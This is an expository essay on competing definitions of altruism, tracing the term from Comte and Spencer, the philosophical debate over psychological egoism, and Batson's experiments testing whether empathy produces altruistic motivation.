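# Defining Altruism by Intention, Benefit or Cost, and Who Counts as Another

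## What the dispute over altruism is about

In everyday speech, altruism is the readiness to help other people without seeking anything in return. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and biologists all study it, but they do not all use the word in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives two uses. Normally, an act is altruistic when it comes from a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. In a broader use, any behaviour that benefits others is altruistic whatever the motive, so a bear that risks her life for her cubs is acting altruistically. Many researchers do not say what they mean by the word. *Prosocial behavior and altruism* (Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, 2021) found a definition in only 70 of the 273 articles on altruism and prosocial behaviour (psychology's wider term for acts that help others) that four psychology journals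 published between January 2010 and May 2021.

### One gift and four verdicts

Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, describe a woman who goes without luxury goods and gives the money to a charity. She does it for the warm glow, the pleasure of having helped. Suppose also that the charity buys grain, that hungry families eat better because of it, and that she never gets the money back. Her motive is then self-regarding, but her gift benefits others and costs her money. Clavien and Chapuisat distinguish four definitions of altruism, and whether she counts as altruistic depends on which one is used.

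| Definition | Where it is common | What makes an act altruistic | The woman's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological altruism | Philosophy, psychology | Concern for another's good motivates it | Not altruistic: she wants the pleasant feeling |
| Preference altruism | Economics | It comes from a preference for helping others at some cost to oneself, whatever lies behind that preference | Altruistic |
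| Behavioural altruism | Experimental economics, evolutionary anthropology | It benefits another at a net cost to the helper, whatever the motive | Altruistic |
| Biological altruism | Evolutionary biology | It lowers the actor's reproductive fitness and raises another organism's | Not altruistic, unless giving reduces her own survival or reproduction |

The behavioural verdict depends on what the definition counts. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) explain in *Altruism as a Thick Concept* that it counts goods, services and resources but not pleasant feelings, so the donor's warm glow does not count as compensation for her gift. If she cares about the hungry families for their own sake, but thieves empty the grain store before anyone eats, the verdicts can reverse. A psychologist could still call the gift altruistic, but an economist who requires an actual benefit could not.

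The same divergence occurs in published research. In laboratory games, many people pay to punish an unfair player, although they gain nothing by it. Economists call this altruistic punishment. It fits the behavioural definition, but Clavien and Chapuisat think that most punishers want the satisfaction of revenge, which rules out psychological altruism. They also quote a 2003 article by the economists Fehr and Fischbacher, who say they will use a behavioural definition and not a psychological one, but on the same page write about the "altruistic motives" of the people they studied. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the findings concern what people did or why they did it.

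### How the word changed its meaning

The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined *altruisme* in 1851. The title page of his *System of Positive Polity*, whose first volume came out that July, carries the motto "Live for others". The historian Thomas Dixon writes in *Altruism* that Comte used the word for the other-regarding social instincts, which he located towards the front of the brain. Comte also founded an atheistic Religion of Humanity, with himself as high priest, and its main aim was to bring egoism under the control of these instincts. The English writer G. H. Lewes introduced the word to English readers in October 1852, according to Keen's *‘Altruism’ Makes a Space for Empathy, 1852*.

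In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the British philosopher Herbert Spencer moved the word "altruism" from feelings to behaviour, applying it to all action, conscious or not, that normally "benefits others instead of benefiting self". This included even a single-celled organism breaking up into the germs of its young. He expected some readers to find so wide a meaning absurd. He answered that the sacrifices are of one kind from the lowest creatures to the highest, because a parent that produces an egg, gives milk or exerts itself for its young always loses bodily substance. He therefore defined altruism by benefit but defended the definition by appealing to cost.

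The older meaning survived alongside his. *A New English Dictionary*, later the *Oxford English Dictionary*, defined altruism in 1884 as devotion to the welfare of others "as a principle of action", according to *Defining Altruism*, a University of Edinburgh master's thesis that draws on Dixon's longer history of the word. Clergymen at first disliked the term, and one asked whether it was a better word than "charity". By the 1890s the Scottish evangelical Henry Drummond was using it as a synonym for Christian love, and socialists had adopted it too. By the end of the century "altruism" could therefore mean an instinct, a kind of behaviour or a moral ideal, as it still can.

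### The candidate criteria

Four criteria recur in the definitions, alone or in combination:

- intention: what the helper is trying to bring about, and for whose sake
- outcome: what actually happens to everyone whom the act affects
- cost to the helper: what the helper gives up
- benefit to others: the good that the act does, or aims to do, for the person helped.

*Defining Altruism* gives a rough count of the criteria scholars use, based on 30 definitions from academic books in English. Of these, 21 required an intention, none rejected that requirement, and the rest did not address it or were unclear. Fourteen required that the recipient actually benefit, while 12 required only the intention to benefit. On cost, 12 required a cost or a risk, three required only that the helper gain nothing, and nine required neither. The positions on benefit and cost were linked. Among the definitions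 that were clear on both, 10 of the 11 that required a cost or risk also required an actual benefit, compared with three of the 11 that did not require a cost or risk. The sample is small. It also leaves out books on biological altruism and includes only two economists, so we can infer little from the agreement on intention about the fields where other definitions are most common.

"Benefit" can mean an intended, expected or actual benefit. Pfattheicher and colleagues note that, if intention defines a prosocial act, praying in private for a sick friend counts as one even if the friend gets no better. Schefczyk and Peacock ask for an expected benefit, meaning that the helper has good enough reasons to believe that the act will help. They hesitate to call it altruism when someone gives a student a lucky mascot before an exam, however sincere the giver. An actual benefit can come about without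 any intention, as when a passenger accidentally leaves a cherished book on a bus and a stranger takes it home and enjoys it.

Outcome is broader than any of these. It includes the act's effects on the helper and on people the helper never had in mind, so an act can benefit its recipient and still have a bad outcome overall. Whether one concept can combine all these criteria is disputed. *Can altruism be unified?*, for instance, denies that the various concepts of altruism share an essence.

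### Helper, recipient and outsider

The helper is the person who acts, and *c* is the helper's net cost. The recipient is the person meant to benefit, and *b* is the recipient's benefit. Outsiders are everyone else the act affects, and *d* is their total net loss, which is negative if they gain on balance.

The cost needs some care, because it is a comparison with what the helper could have done instead:

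*c* = *U*(best alternative) − *U*(act)

Here *U* is the helper's net gain from an act, including all later returns. Suppose a teacher tutors a neighbour's child for an hour for 20 pounds when she could have earned 50 elsewhere. She is 20 pounds richer than if she had stayed at home, but *c*, the difference between what she could have earned and what she did earn, is 30 pounds. Economists call this difference an opportunity cost.

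In this notation, an act is behaviourally altruistic when the recipient's benefit *b* and the helper's cost *c* are both greater than zero. Biologists use the same two conditions but measure both quantities in reproductive fitness. On the motive account, whether an act is altruistic depends on whether the helper wants *b* for the recipient's sake, not on the actual size of *b*.

The letter *d* appears in none of these definitions. Return to the gift of grain, and suppose that the charity buys it at a local market, where the price then rises for families who receive none of it. If the effects can all be measured in one unit of well-being, the donor might lose 100, the recipients gain 300 and the other buyers lose 250. The total effect is

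*b* − *c* − *d* = 300 − 100 − 250 = −50.

The gift is behaviourally altruistic, but it leaves the people concerned worse off overall. The two conditions for behavioural altruism can be checked without a common unit, since each only requires a quantity to be above zero. Calculating the overall effect means adding gains and losses in a common unit, which is often hard to find when they fall on different people.

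One question the four criteria leave open is who can be the "other" whom an altruist helps. Pfattheicher and colleagues found definitions in which the recipient is an individual, a group or society at large. Some scholars insist that the recipient be a person, while others include animals.

The other question is what the helper owes to outsiders. Spencer noticed that a society which preaches self-sacrifice for neighbours may applaud the "unscrupulous sacrifice of alien fellow-creatures". Some psychologists define prosocial behaviour as whatever the actor's society values, and Pfattheicher and colleagues observe that militant acts against another group could then count as prosocial. *Defining Altruism* instead proposes that an independent arbiter should judge whether a decision was altruistic, representing the largest community that the decision affects directly or indirectly. Such an arbiter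 would have to consider the other grain buyers.

### What altruism is, whether it exists and whether it is good

Arguments about altruism often go wrong because people answer one of these questions when someone has asked another. *Altruism*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of the idea, gives an example. One person claims that true altruism does not exist, meaning that nobody's motives are ever entirely free of self-interest. Another replies that it plainly does, since many people do charitable work at a cost to themselves. This reply is about behaviour, so it does not address the claim about motives.

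Whether altruism exists depends on the definition. Biological altruism exists, since most honeybee workers never breed and spend their lives rearing and defending the queen's offspring. Behavioural altruism has experimental support, because people give money anonymously to strangers in laboratory games. Clavien and Chapuisat caution, however, that an act that leaves someone worse off at the end of a game may belong to a strategy that benefits them over a lifetime. The dispute is over psychological altruism. Its opponents defend psychological egoism, the thesis that self-interest ultimately motivates all human action. Clavien and Chapuisat suspect that this controversy may never end, because it is so hard to show that no unconscious self-interested motive contributed to an act.

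Whether altruism is good is an evaluative question, while the other two are descriptive. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly separate description from evaluation. Schefczyk and Peacock call altruism a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruelty" does. If a speaker calls a man who helped Nazi war criminals escape prosecution an altruist, listeners will often assume that she approves of what he did. Schefczyk and Peacock therefore consider a definition on which an act must be morally permissible to count as altruistic, but they raise a difficulty for it. In their example, a father dies saving his own child when he could have saved five others instead. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by the total good it produces, must hold that he acted wrongly, but can still plausibly call him altruistic.

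According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may admire something in a helper's motive and still think she ought not to have acted as she did. Separating these judgements has a practical benefit, because with a purely descriptive definition of altruism, people who disagree about whether an act was right can still agree about whether it was altruistic. This is most useful when the help left outsiders worse off.

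The existence of altruism does not show that it is good. Merz (1906) remarked that Comte took the growth of altruistic feeling in history as a sign of what ought to be. Dixon finds a similar gap in the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument in *The Selfish Gene*, which urged readers to teach altruism because humans are born selfish but gave no reason to prefer altruism to individualism. John Stuart Mill shared Comte's concern for the general happiness but thought his ideal contradictory, since it was supposed to make everyone happy through each person's painful self-sacrifice.

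### Acts, motives and persons

A motive, an act and a person can each be altruistic, but the tests differ. A driver may slow down near a playground because she cares about the children and because she fears a penalty for reckless driving. The first motive is purely altruistic and the second purely self-interested, but the act is both because she acts from both motives.

People are harder to classify than acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person who never does anything unless it is best for himself. He may still be glad, each time, that others benefit too. All his acts could then be altruistic in the weak sense, which requires only that another's good be one of the motives. None would be altruistic in the strong sense, in which the helper expects to lose by the act. Most people would hesitate to call him an altruistic person.

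Altruism is also easy to confuse with cooperation, reciprocity and justice. Cooperation is joint work towards a common goal that benefits everyone involved. Reciprocity is an exchange of help over time, and a helper who can count on receiving as much help in return bears no net cost. Justice concerns what people have a claim to. Someone who returns a borrowed book on the promised day is keeping her word, while giving a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it is altruistic.

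## Altruism as a matter of motive

Most philosophers who write about altruism define it by the helper's motive. John Doris, Stephen Stich, Lachlan Walmsley and Armin Schulz set out what they call the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. It counts an act as altruistic when an ultimate desire for another person's well-being helps to produce it. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, whereas an instrumental desire is for something the person believes will lead to something else she wants. The act need not succeed in helping or cost the helper anything.

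Psychological egoists accept that people often want to help each other, but they claim that every such desire is instrumental to self-interest. The dispute is therefore about which desires are ultimate.

### How one desire produces another

The standard account relies on a familiar picture of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together cause a further desire. The example in *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* is a trip for coffee, which we can fill in as follows:

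1. A woman wants an espresso.
2. She believes that the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street.
3. The desire and the belief together cause a new desire, to go to the espresso bar.
4. She also believes that the bar is to her left, so she comes to want to turn left.
5. Turning left is something she can simply do, so she does it without needing any further desire.

Everything she wants besides the espresso is instrumental to getting it. If she hears that the bar has closed, she will stop wanting to go there, because that desire depended on her believing she could get an espresso there.

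Self-interest can motivate a rescue. In *Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the apparent contradiction, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. By his own account, he really did want the piglets safe, but only as a means to his peace of mind.

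Some desires must be ultimate, meaning that they arise without the thought that satisfying them will help to satisfy another desire. Suppose Lincoln wanted peace of mind only to work well, and wanted to work well only to get something else. If every desire were instrumental in this way, the series would go on forever or return to its starting point, and either way nothing would explain why he wanted any of these things.

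A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. *Unto Others* (1998), by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, is one of the main books in the recent debate. In a passage that Brunero quotes in *The Philosophical Forum*, they define an instrumental desire as wanting something "solely as a means". A man may hope that a sick friend recovers because he is fond of him and also because the friend owes him money. His desire is not merely instrumental, because he would want the recovery even if the friend owed him nothing.

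### Desires that are neither egoistic nor altruistic

May calls a desire egoistic if it concerns only what the person takes to be her own benefit, and altruistic if it concerns what she takes to be the benefit of at least one other person. The classification depends on how she sees the situation. May imagines a man who sees someone with burning hair and wants to help, not realising that he is looking into a mirror. His desire is altruistic, although he is the one in danger.

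Some desires are hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic. Someone may want her friend's suffering to end, but also want to be the one who ends it. Stich, Doris and Erica Roedder concluded from cases like this that both egoism and altruism are somewhat vague.

Some desires are clearly neither for one's own good nor for another's. In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler compared revenge with friendship. A man may run "upon certain ruin" to harm an enemy, as another may to save a friend. Butler denied that either acts from self-love, his term for the general desire for one's own happiness. He added that love of the arts is a desire for something other than another person's harm or good.

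Revenge is an uncertain example, since an avenger might want his enemy's ruin only for the relief it would bring him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris and colleagues say it is a harder question whether anyone ever wants another person's harm for its own sake. They also give examples that do not depend on the answer, such as the desire to preserve great works of art, do one's moral duty or obey God's commandments. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral. May notes that the madman could arrange this in his will, so he need not hope to enjoy the spectacle.

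Psychological egoism is the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested, so a single exception would make it false. That exception would not have to be altruistic. People who ultimately wanted only to feel pleasure and to obey God would not be egoists, but none of them would want another person's good for its own sake.

The same distinction applies to people who do a great deal for others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, Richard Kraut describes a student of literature who thinks James Joyce's *Ulysses* is one of the supreme achievements of the human mind. The student wants each generation to learn the skills needed to read it, because the novel deserves readers. His efforts might enrich many lives, but he is devoted to the book and not to its readers. A teacher who passes on the same skills because she thinks reading will make her pupils' lives better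 acts altruistically.

### Moral motives and altruistic motives

Kraut uses the example of a borrowed book to distinguish moral motives from altruistic ones, which people often treat as the same. The owner benefits from getting the book back, but the borrower returns it to keep a promise, not to benefit the owner.

Moral and altruistic motives can also conflict. In another of Kraut's examples, a mother thinks her adult son would benefit from her advice, but keeps quiet because she thinks it is not her place to interfere. Her motive is moral but hardly altruistic, since she fears he will decide badly without her.

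On the standard account, some admirable people are not altruists. Immanuel Kant held that conduct has true moral worth only when a person acts from duty rather than inclination. If a woman visits the sick purely because she believes she ought to, and her ultimate desire is to do her duty, she is neither an egoist nor an altruist.

Some philosophers use the word more widely. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, by Doris and colleagues, quotes a 2017 chapter in which Thomas Schramme describes altruism as the capacity to take the moral point of view, together with a disposition to act on it. He calls it the "internalized pull of morality". The borrower, the silent mother and the dutiful visitor could all be altruists in this sense. Neera Badhwar observed in 1993 that moral philosophers of the last two centuries had typically treated altruism as identical with moral concern. Schramme accepts that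 having both a wide and a narrow use of the word may cause confusion.

The wider use makes some questions harder to ask, though the disagreement may be only about words. Suppose a mother lies to get her daughter a school place that should have gone to another child. On the standard account, she acts altruistically if she wants her daughter's good for its own sake, and we can then ask whether she acted wrongly. On Schramme's account, she has arguably set the moral point of view aside, so her act is not altruistic. The narrower, standard meaning is more useful for anyone who wants to describe her motive before judging what she did.

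### Mixed and pure motives

On the standard account, a driver who slows down near a playground acts altruistically if concern for the children is part of her reason for doing so, even if she also fears punishment. Kraut adds that she need not be trying to make the children better off, since trying not to harm them also counts. Her act can be altruistic even if she has plenty of time and loses nothing by driving slowly. The standard account also does not require that her concern would have been enough to make her slow down without the fear of punishment.

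Kraut calls an act purely altruistic when it has no self-interested motive. He warns against confusing pure altruism with sacrifice. In his example, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that someone else can have it, without gaining or giving up anything himself.

One weak form of psychological egoism holds that people sometimes want another's good for its own sake, but never without also wanting their own good. Kraut finds this the hardest form of egoism to refute, because people do not know all of their own motives. He points out that the same doubt applies to pure self-interest. Much of what people do for themselves affects others whom they care about to some degree, so it is not easy to show that anyone ever acts purely for her own sake.

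A mixed motive is not obviously worse than a pure one. Aristotle thought that generosity and justice are part of living well, so a person who is generous to a friend achieves his own good as well as the friend's. He also thought that in the best friendships each person benefits the other for the other's sake. On his view the friend is not a mere means, even though the friendship is part of the helper's own good life.

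### The argument from hunger

In its strong form, psychological egoism denies that anyone ever ultimately wants another's good. An egoist who bases this on her own experience of people invites the reply that other people have had different experiences. Some egoists therefore argue from the nature of desire. Kraut reconstructs one such argument from ideas in Plato's dialogues:

1. What moves people to act is always a desire.
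2. All desires are like hunger. A hungry person does not want food for its own sake, but for the feeling of satisfaction that eating will bring.
3. Therefore, whenever people act, what they are ultimately after is their own feeling of satisfaction.

If the argument works, a woman who gives a friend a present wants the friend to be pleased only as a means to her own pleasant feeling, just as a hungry person wants bread.

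Kraut objects to the comparison with hunger because he thinks many desires are not for a feeling. He considers a parent who sets aside money so that her young children will prosper long after her death. She will not be alive to enjoy their prosperity, and she gets little satisfaction now because she can only hope that the money will make a difference. She wants her children to do well. If she needs the money herself, she is also knowingly giving up some of her own good for theirs.

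Butler would not have accepted the premise even for hunger. He thought that an appetite is for an external thing, and that the pleasure of getting it depends on the appetite. Without the appetite, he argued, people would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". May cites Williams's distinction between desiring the satisfaction of one's desire and desiring one's own satisfaction. In the first sense, a desire is satisfied when what the person wanted happens. In the second, satisfaction is a pleasant feeling. When the children prosper after the parent's death, her desire is satisfied in the first sense, but she feels nothing. Even if everyone tries to satisfy their own desires in the first sense, this does not show that everyone is self-interested.

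An egoist could respond by defining self-interest as getting whatever one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* tests this definition with two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and the second pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, so on this definition they are equally selfish. The definition makes egoism true, but it ignores the difference between the soldiers that people use the word "selfish" to mark. It also turns egoism into a claim that no observation could refute, which is not what egoists intend.

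Butler's argument about the stone does not refute egoism, however, although many philosophers have thought that it does. Sober and Wilson's objection, which May sets out, is that Butler shows only this much:

desire for food → eating → pleasure

An egoist who thinks that pleasure is the only ultimate aim can accept all of it and add an earlier step:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

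Some pleasures, such as the taste of sugar, also seem to need no prior desire. Similarly, Lincoln's relief may show that he wanted the piglets safe, but not whether he wanted it for their sake. Butler's argument does show that egoists cannot prove their case by pointing to the pleasure that helpers feel, because that pleasure may be a by-product.

Philosophical argument alone therefore doesn't settle which desires are ultimate, and the psychologist Daniel Batson has tried to find out by experiment. Mendonca Junior (2023), in *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires*, thinks the standard definition makes the question almost impossible to answer, and he recommends abandoning that definition and treating altruism as a virtue instead. But a definition can be right even when it is hard to apply. We can know what it means to care about a friend for her own sake without being sure who does.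 The difficulty is a better reason to be cautious about particular people's motives than to change what the word means.

### Reasons without a prior desire

The other premise of the hunger argument, that what moves people to act is always a desire, is also open to question. If "desire" means whatever inner state moves a person to act, the premise is trivially true. In the ordinary sense of the word, it is false, because people often say that they don't want to do something but think they ought to, and then do it. Kraut describes someone who meets a confused and off-putting stranger in a public place, sees that he needs help and offers it, despite the delay and discomfort. Seeing his need and judging that she therefore ought to help are enough to explain what she does. Adding that she "wanted to" would explain nothing more, and might wrongly suggest that she expected to enjoy it.

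Kraut draws here on Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel distinguished desires that come over people, as appetites do, from desires that people reach by deliberating. Whenever someone acts for a reason, it is true that she wanted to act. But she may want to act because she sees the reason, and then her desire is not what makes it a reason. Nagel thought that altruism works this way. Another person's interest can directly give the helper a reason to act, provided that she recognises the other as a person no less real than herself. If a man discovers that he is standing on someone's sore toe, the pain is a reason for him to move his foot, whatever he wanted a moment earlier.

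Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that reason alone never moves anyone to act. They can reply that the man must already have had some standing desire, if only to do what he has reason to do, because otherwise it is unclear how recognising a reason could cause his foot to move. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a middle position that Nagel described but did not adopt. On this view, all motivation involves desire, but desires do not come before reason, and people can assess them rationally.

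The standard account can accommodate either side. May uses "desire" for any mental state that motivates, which includes a concern that arises from recognising someone's need. No earlier desire produced that concern, so it counts as ultimate. Altruism becomes harder to distinguish from duty, because Kraut's helper both sees the stranger's need and judges that she ought to help. Her motive is altruistic to the extent that his need moves her. If she cared only about doing what she ought, and considered his need only to work out what that was, her motive would be moral but not altruistic.

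### Whether a desire's source matters

An egoist may look for self-interest in how an ultimate desire arose. Perhaps infants want things only for themselves, learn that kindness brings rewards, and in time come to want other people's good for its own sake. *Egoism* replies that this story gives up psychological egoism, since it ends with people who ultimately want something other than their own welfare. May makes a similar point about evolution. People may desire water only because the desire helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they still desire water, not the spread of their genes.

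Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, argue that the source of a desire to help matters. They classify helpers both by what they want and by the kind of mechanism that produced the desire. They call a mechanism selfish if natural selection favoured it only because it increased its bearer's own reproductive success. Their main example is learning by reward. Even a sea slug can learn to repeat what has brought it rewards, and they see no reason why other animals should not acquire desires in a similar way.

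Piccinini and Schulz call a mechanism altruistic if natural selection favoured it at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. An inborn tendency to want to soothe a crying baby is an example. A mechanism can also be neutral, as when habit leads someone to want to help an individual they have helped many times. They count urges as desires, so a parent who feels an immediate urge to soothe a baby can be an altruist without deliberating. They do not count reflexes as desires, so a cow that releases milk by reflex is neither an egoist nor an altruist.

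| What the helper wants | Desire from an altruistic or neutral mechanism | Desire from a selfish mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good, for its own sake | Classical altruism: a parent wants to help a child in need | Nonclassical altruism: a soldier has learned to care about his comrades |
| Neither another's good nor her own | Impersonal agency: a volunteer defends her community for the adventure | Impersonal agency |
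| Her own good | Egoism: a helper expects repayment | Egoism |

Piccinini and Schulz use soldiers as an example. Military training and combat, with their rewards and punishments, often leave soldiers genuinely caring about their comrades. Piccinini and Schulz think this care resembles family affection in its content but not in its origin.

They require that a nonclassical altruist's desire be ultimate. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which Schulz co-wrote, summarizes their view more broadly, so that it also includes instrumental desires for another's good. On that version, Lincoln would be a nonclassical altruist even if he saved the piglets only for his own peace of mind, and so would someone who gives to charity only for the warm glow. This would almost erase the distinction between altruists and egoists who help others. The narrower version in the original paper is easier to defend.

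The main argument for letting a desire's source affect its classification is that people traditionally thought of altruism as free of any egoistic taint. Piccinini and Schulz say that nonclassical altruism produces desires to help "for one's sake", but this phrase can refer to a desire's aim or to its origin. Lincoln, by his own account, saved the piglets for his own sake, since his aim was peace of mind. A soldier who drags a wounded comrade to safety may care about him only because such care brought rewards in the past. But if he now wants only for his comrade to live, he is helping for the comrade's sake in the sense that matters to the standard account.

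Judging desires by their evolutionary history also makes the classification of parental love depend on a technical choice. Helping one's children usually increases both their reproductive success and one's own. Piccinini and Schulz can treat parental love as classical altruism only because they count a mechanism as altruistic even when it also benefits its bearer. Under a stricter definition, a mother's love for her child could be classified differently, even though she would feel and do the same things.

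It therefore seems better to classify an act by the desires that produce it now and to treat the source of those desires as a separate fact. The source can still be evidence about which desires are ultimate, and it may help to predict how long a desire will last. The question of how long a desire will last also arises for AI systems trained by reward. May describes a test of this kind that the philosopher Michael Slote considered in 1964. Slote thought that if a desire to help others disappears once it no longer brings any reward, this supports the view that the desire was instrumental all along. The inference is not certain, because a desire that was never a means to anything can also fade, as when affection for a distant friend weakens. *Egoism* reports that egoists have not produced evidence that desires for other people's good generally depend on reward in this way. Piccinini and Schulz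 predict that stronger bonds between unrelated people, together with rewards for wanting to help, can produce a readiness to help that lasts long after the encouragement has stopped.

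## Testing whether help is altruistically motivated

If altruism depends on a person's ultimate desires, we need to find out what those desires are. We can see a woman give money to a charity without knowing why she does it, and she may not know herself. An egoist can always suggest something she might get out of it. Mendonca Junior notes that this could be an external reward, such as praise, or an internal one, such as feeling good afterwards. He adds that people have traditionally regarded egoistic explanations as simpler. He concludes that the standard account makes altruistic motivation impossible to verify, and therefore of little use to science.

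Experimental psychologists can reply that we can learn more about a motive from how behaviour changes with circumstances than from a single act. Lincoln said that he saved the piglets for his own peace of mind. A man who cared about the piglets for their own sake would also have saved them. But suppose that someone had offered each man a drug that would make him forget the piglets at once. If Lincoln was right about his motive, we would expect him to take the drug instead of rescuing them. We would expect the other man to refuse it, because the piglets would still drown. The two motives lead to different behaviour when there is an easier way to satisfy one but not the other.

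### The empathy-altruism hypothesis

Daniel Batson and his colleagues have used this method for about four decades. They start from an old idea, found in Thomas Aquinas and Adam Smith, that people help because another person's distress moves them. Batson calls this response empathy, meaning feeling sympathetic, compassionate or softhearted towards someone who is suffering. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling upset or alarmed oneself. The empathy-altruism hypothesis, as Batson and Shaw (1991) state it in *Evidence for Altruism*, is that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it. The hypothesis allows that people who feel empathy may still not help, since they may want something else more, and that people who feel none may help for other reasons.

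To test the hypothesis, experimenters must make some people feel more empathy than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two techniques. In 1969 Ezra Stotland asked some people to imagine how a person felt during a painful medical procedure and others to watch the person's movements. Those who imagined the feelings reported more empathy. In 1975 Dennis Krebs found that people reacted more strongly to the pain of someone similar to themselves and were more willing to make a sacrifice to help that person.

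Empathy does seem to be linked to helping. John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) had people take the perspective of a young woman with two different problems, focusing on one of them. Empathy made people more likely to help her, but only with the problem that had aroused it. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) confirmed the link in an online study of 680 people that was preregistered, meaning they published their analysis plan before collecting the data.

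An egoist can accept all of this. Empathy may be unpleasant, and people may help in order to end that feeling. They may also help to avoid the guilt or disapproval they expect if they ignore someone whose plight moves them. Batson therefore takes each egoistic explanation in turn and looks for a situation in which egoists and altruists would behave differently.

### Elaine and the chance to leave

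The aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis is the egoistic view that people who feel empathy help to stop feeling bad. If it is true, they should be just as content to leave when leaving is easy. People who want the sufferer to be better off for her own sake should help whether or not leaving is easy, because leaving doesn't help her.

Batson and four colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), with 44 female students. The procedure was as follows:

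1. Each student watched another student, Elaine, on what she took to be closed-circuit television. Elaine was really working for the experimenters, and the broadcast was a scripted recording.
2. Elaine tried to carry out a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals, which she clearly found very uncomfortable.
3. After the second trial, Elaine told Martha, the assistant giving the shocks, that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them.
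4. Martha suggested that the student who was watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would.

The experimenters varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very similar to or very different from the student's own, which the experimenters had collected weeks earlier. The experimenters varied the ease of escape by telling some students that they could leave if they refused to help, and others that in that case they would have to watch eight more trials.

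The table gives the amount of helping that each hypothesis implies and the pattern that Batson and his colleagues found.

| Condition | If people help to end their own discomfort | If empathy produces altruism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, easy escape | Low | Low | Low |
| Low empathy, difficult escape | High | High | High |
| High empathy, easy escape | Low | High | High |
| High empathy, difficult escape | High | High | High |

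The hypotheses differ in their predictions only for the condition with high empathy and easy escape. Students in this condition could have escaped the unpleasant sight by going home, yet they tended to volunteer for the shocks. The experiment averaged only 11 students per condition, but Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in a different way and used a different person in need.

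The pattern did not hold in an experiment that Batson and others published in 1983. They told the students that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy now tended to leave if they could do so easily. The wish to avoid severe pain may have been stronger than the wish to help, so the result does not refute the empathy-altruism hypothesis. Batson's group had expected the result, so they did not invent this explanation afterwards. But the experiment does suggest that whatever empathy produced in these students was usually not strong enough to make them help when helping would be very painful.

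A more serious objection targets Batson's assumption that students who left would soon stop feeling bad about Elaine, and that they knew this. Doris and his co-authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call this the "out of sight, out of mind" assumption, and they develop the objection from a suggestion Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein made in 1991. If your mother were in grave distress and you walked away, you would not expect to forget about her. Students who felt strong empathy for Elaine may likewise have expected her suffering to keep troubling them at home. Only helping would then bring relief, so an egoist would also predict a high level of helping in the crucial condition, and the experiment would not favour either hypothesis.

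Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) answered this objection with a further experiment, which varied how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when people thought this would be comparatively easy. So the fear of distressing memories does not seem to explain much of the helping in situations like Elaine's. It may explain more when the sufferer is a parent or close friend, because people would find it harder to stop thinking about them.

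### Janet and the chance to refuse in secret

Another egoistic explanation is that people help because they fear disapproval. On this view, empathy increases helping because people expect more disapproval when they refuse someone whose plight is moving. Jim Fultz, Batson and three colleagues tested this in 1986 by letting some people refuse without anyone knowing.

The researchers told students that the study was about how people form impressions. Each student read two notes from "Janet Arnold", a first-year student from another state who wrote that she was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some students to read the notes objectively and concentrate on Janet's techniques for getting her message across, and told others to imagine how she felt. After the students recorded their impressions, they were unexpectedly offered a chance to join a study of long-term relationships,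 in which they would meet Janet. Those who agreed also said how much time they would spend with her over the next month.

The experimenters took several steps to make refusal secret for some students:

- Janet's notes came in a sealed envelope, and the student learned that nobody else would ever read them.
- The questionnaires about the student's reactions were anonymous.
- The student returned her answer to a professor in a sealed envelope, and she had reason to think that he knew nothing of Janet's loneliness.
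- Janet would hear about the invitation only if the student accepted it.

The other students had no envelope for their answer. The experimenter would read both the notes and the questionnaire, and Janet would learn if they refused.

| Condition | If people help to avoid disapproval | If empathy produces altruism | Result in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, secret refusal | Less help | Less help | Less help |
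| Low empathy, known refusal | Less help | Less help | Less help |
| High empathy, secret refusal | Less help | More help | More help |
| High empathy, known refusal | More help | More help | More help |

The students who imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not anyone would know if they refused. In an earlier study in the same paper, the experimenters made every refusal secret and measured empathy by asking students how they felt. Again, students who reported more empathy offered more help. Fultz and his colleagues concluded that these students were not helping out of fear of a bad reputation.

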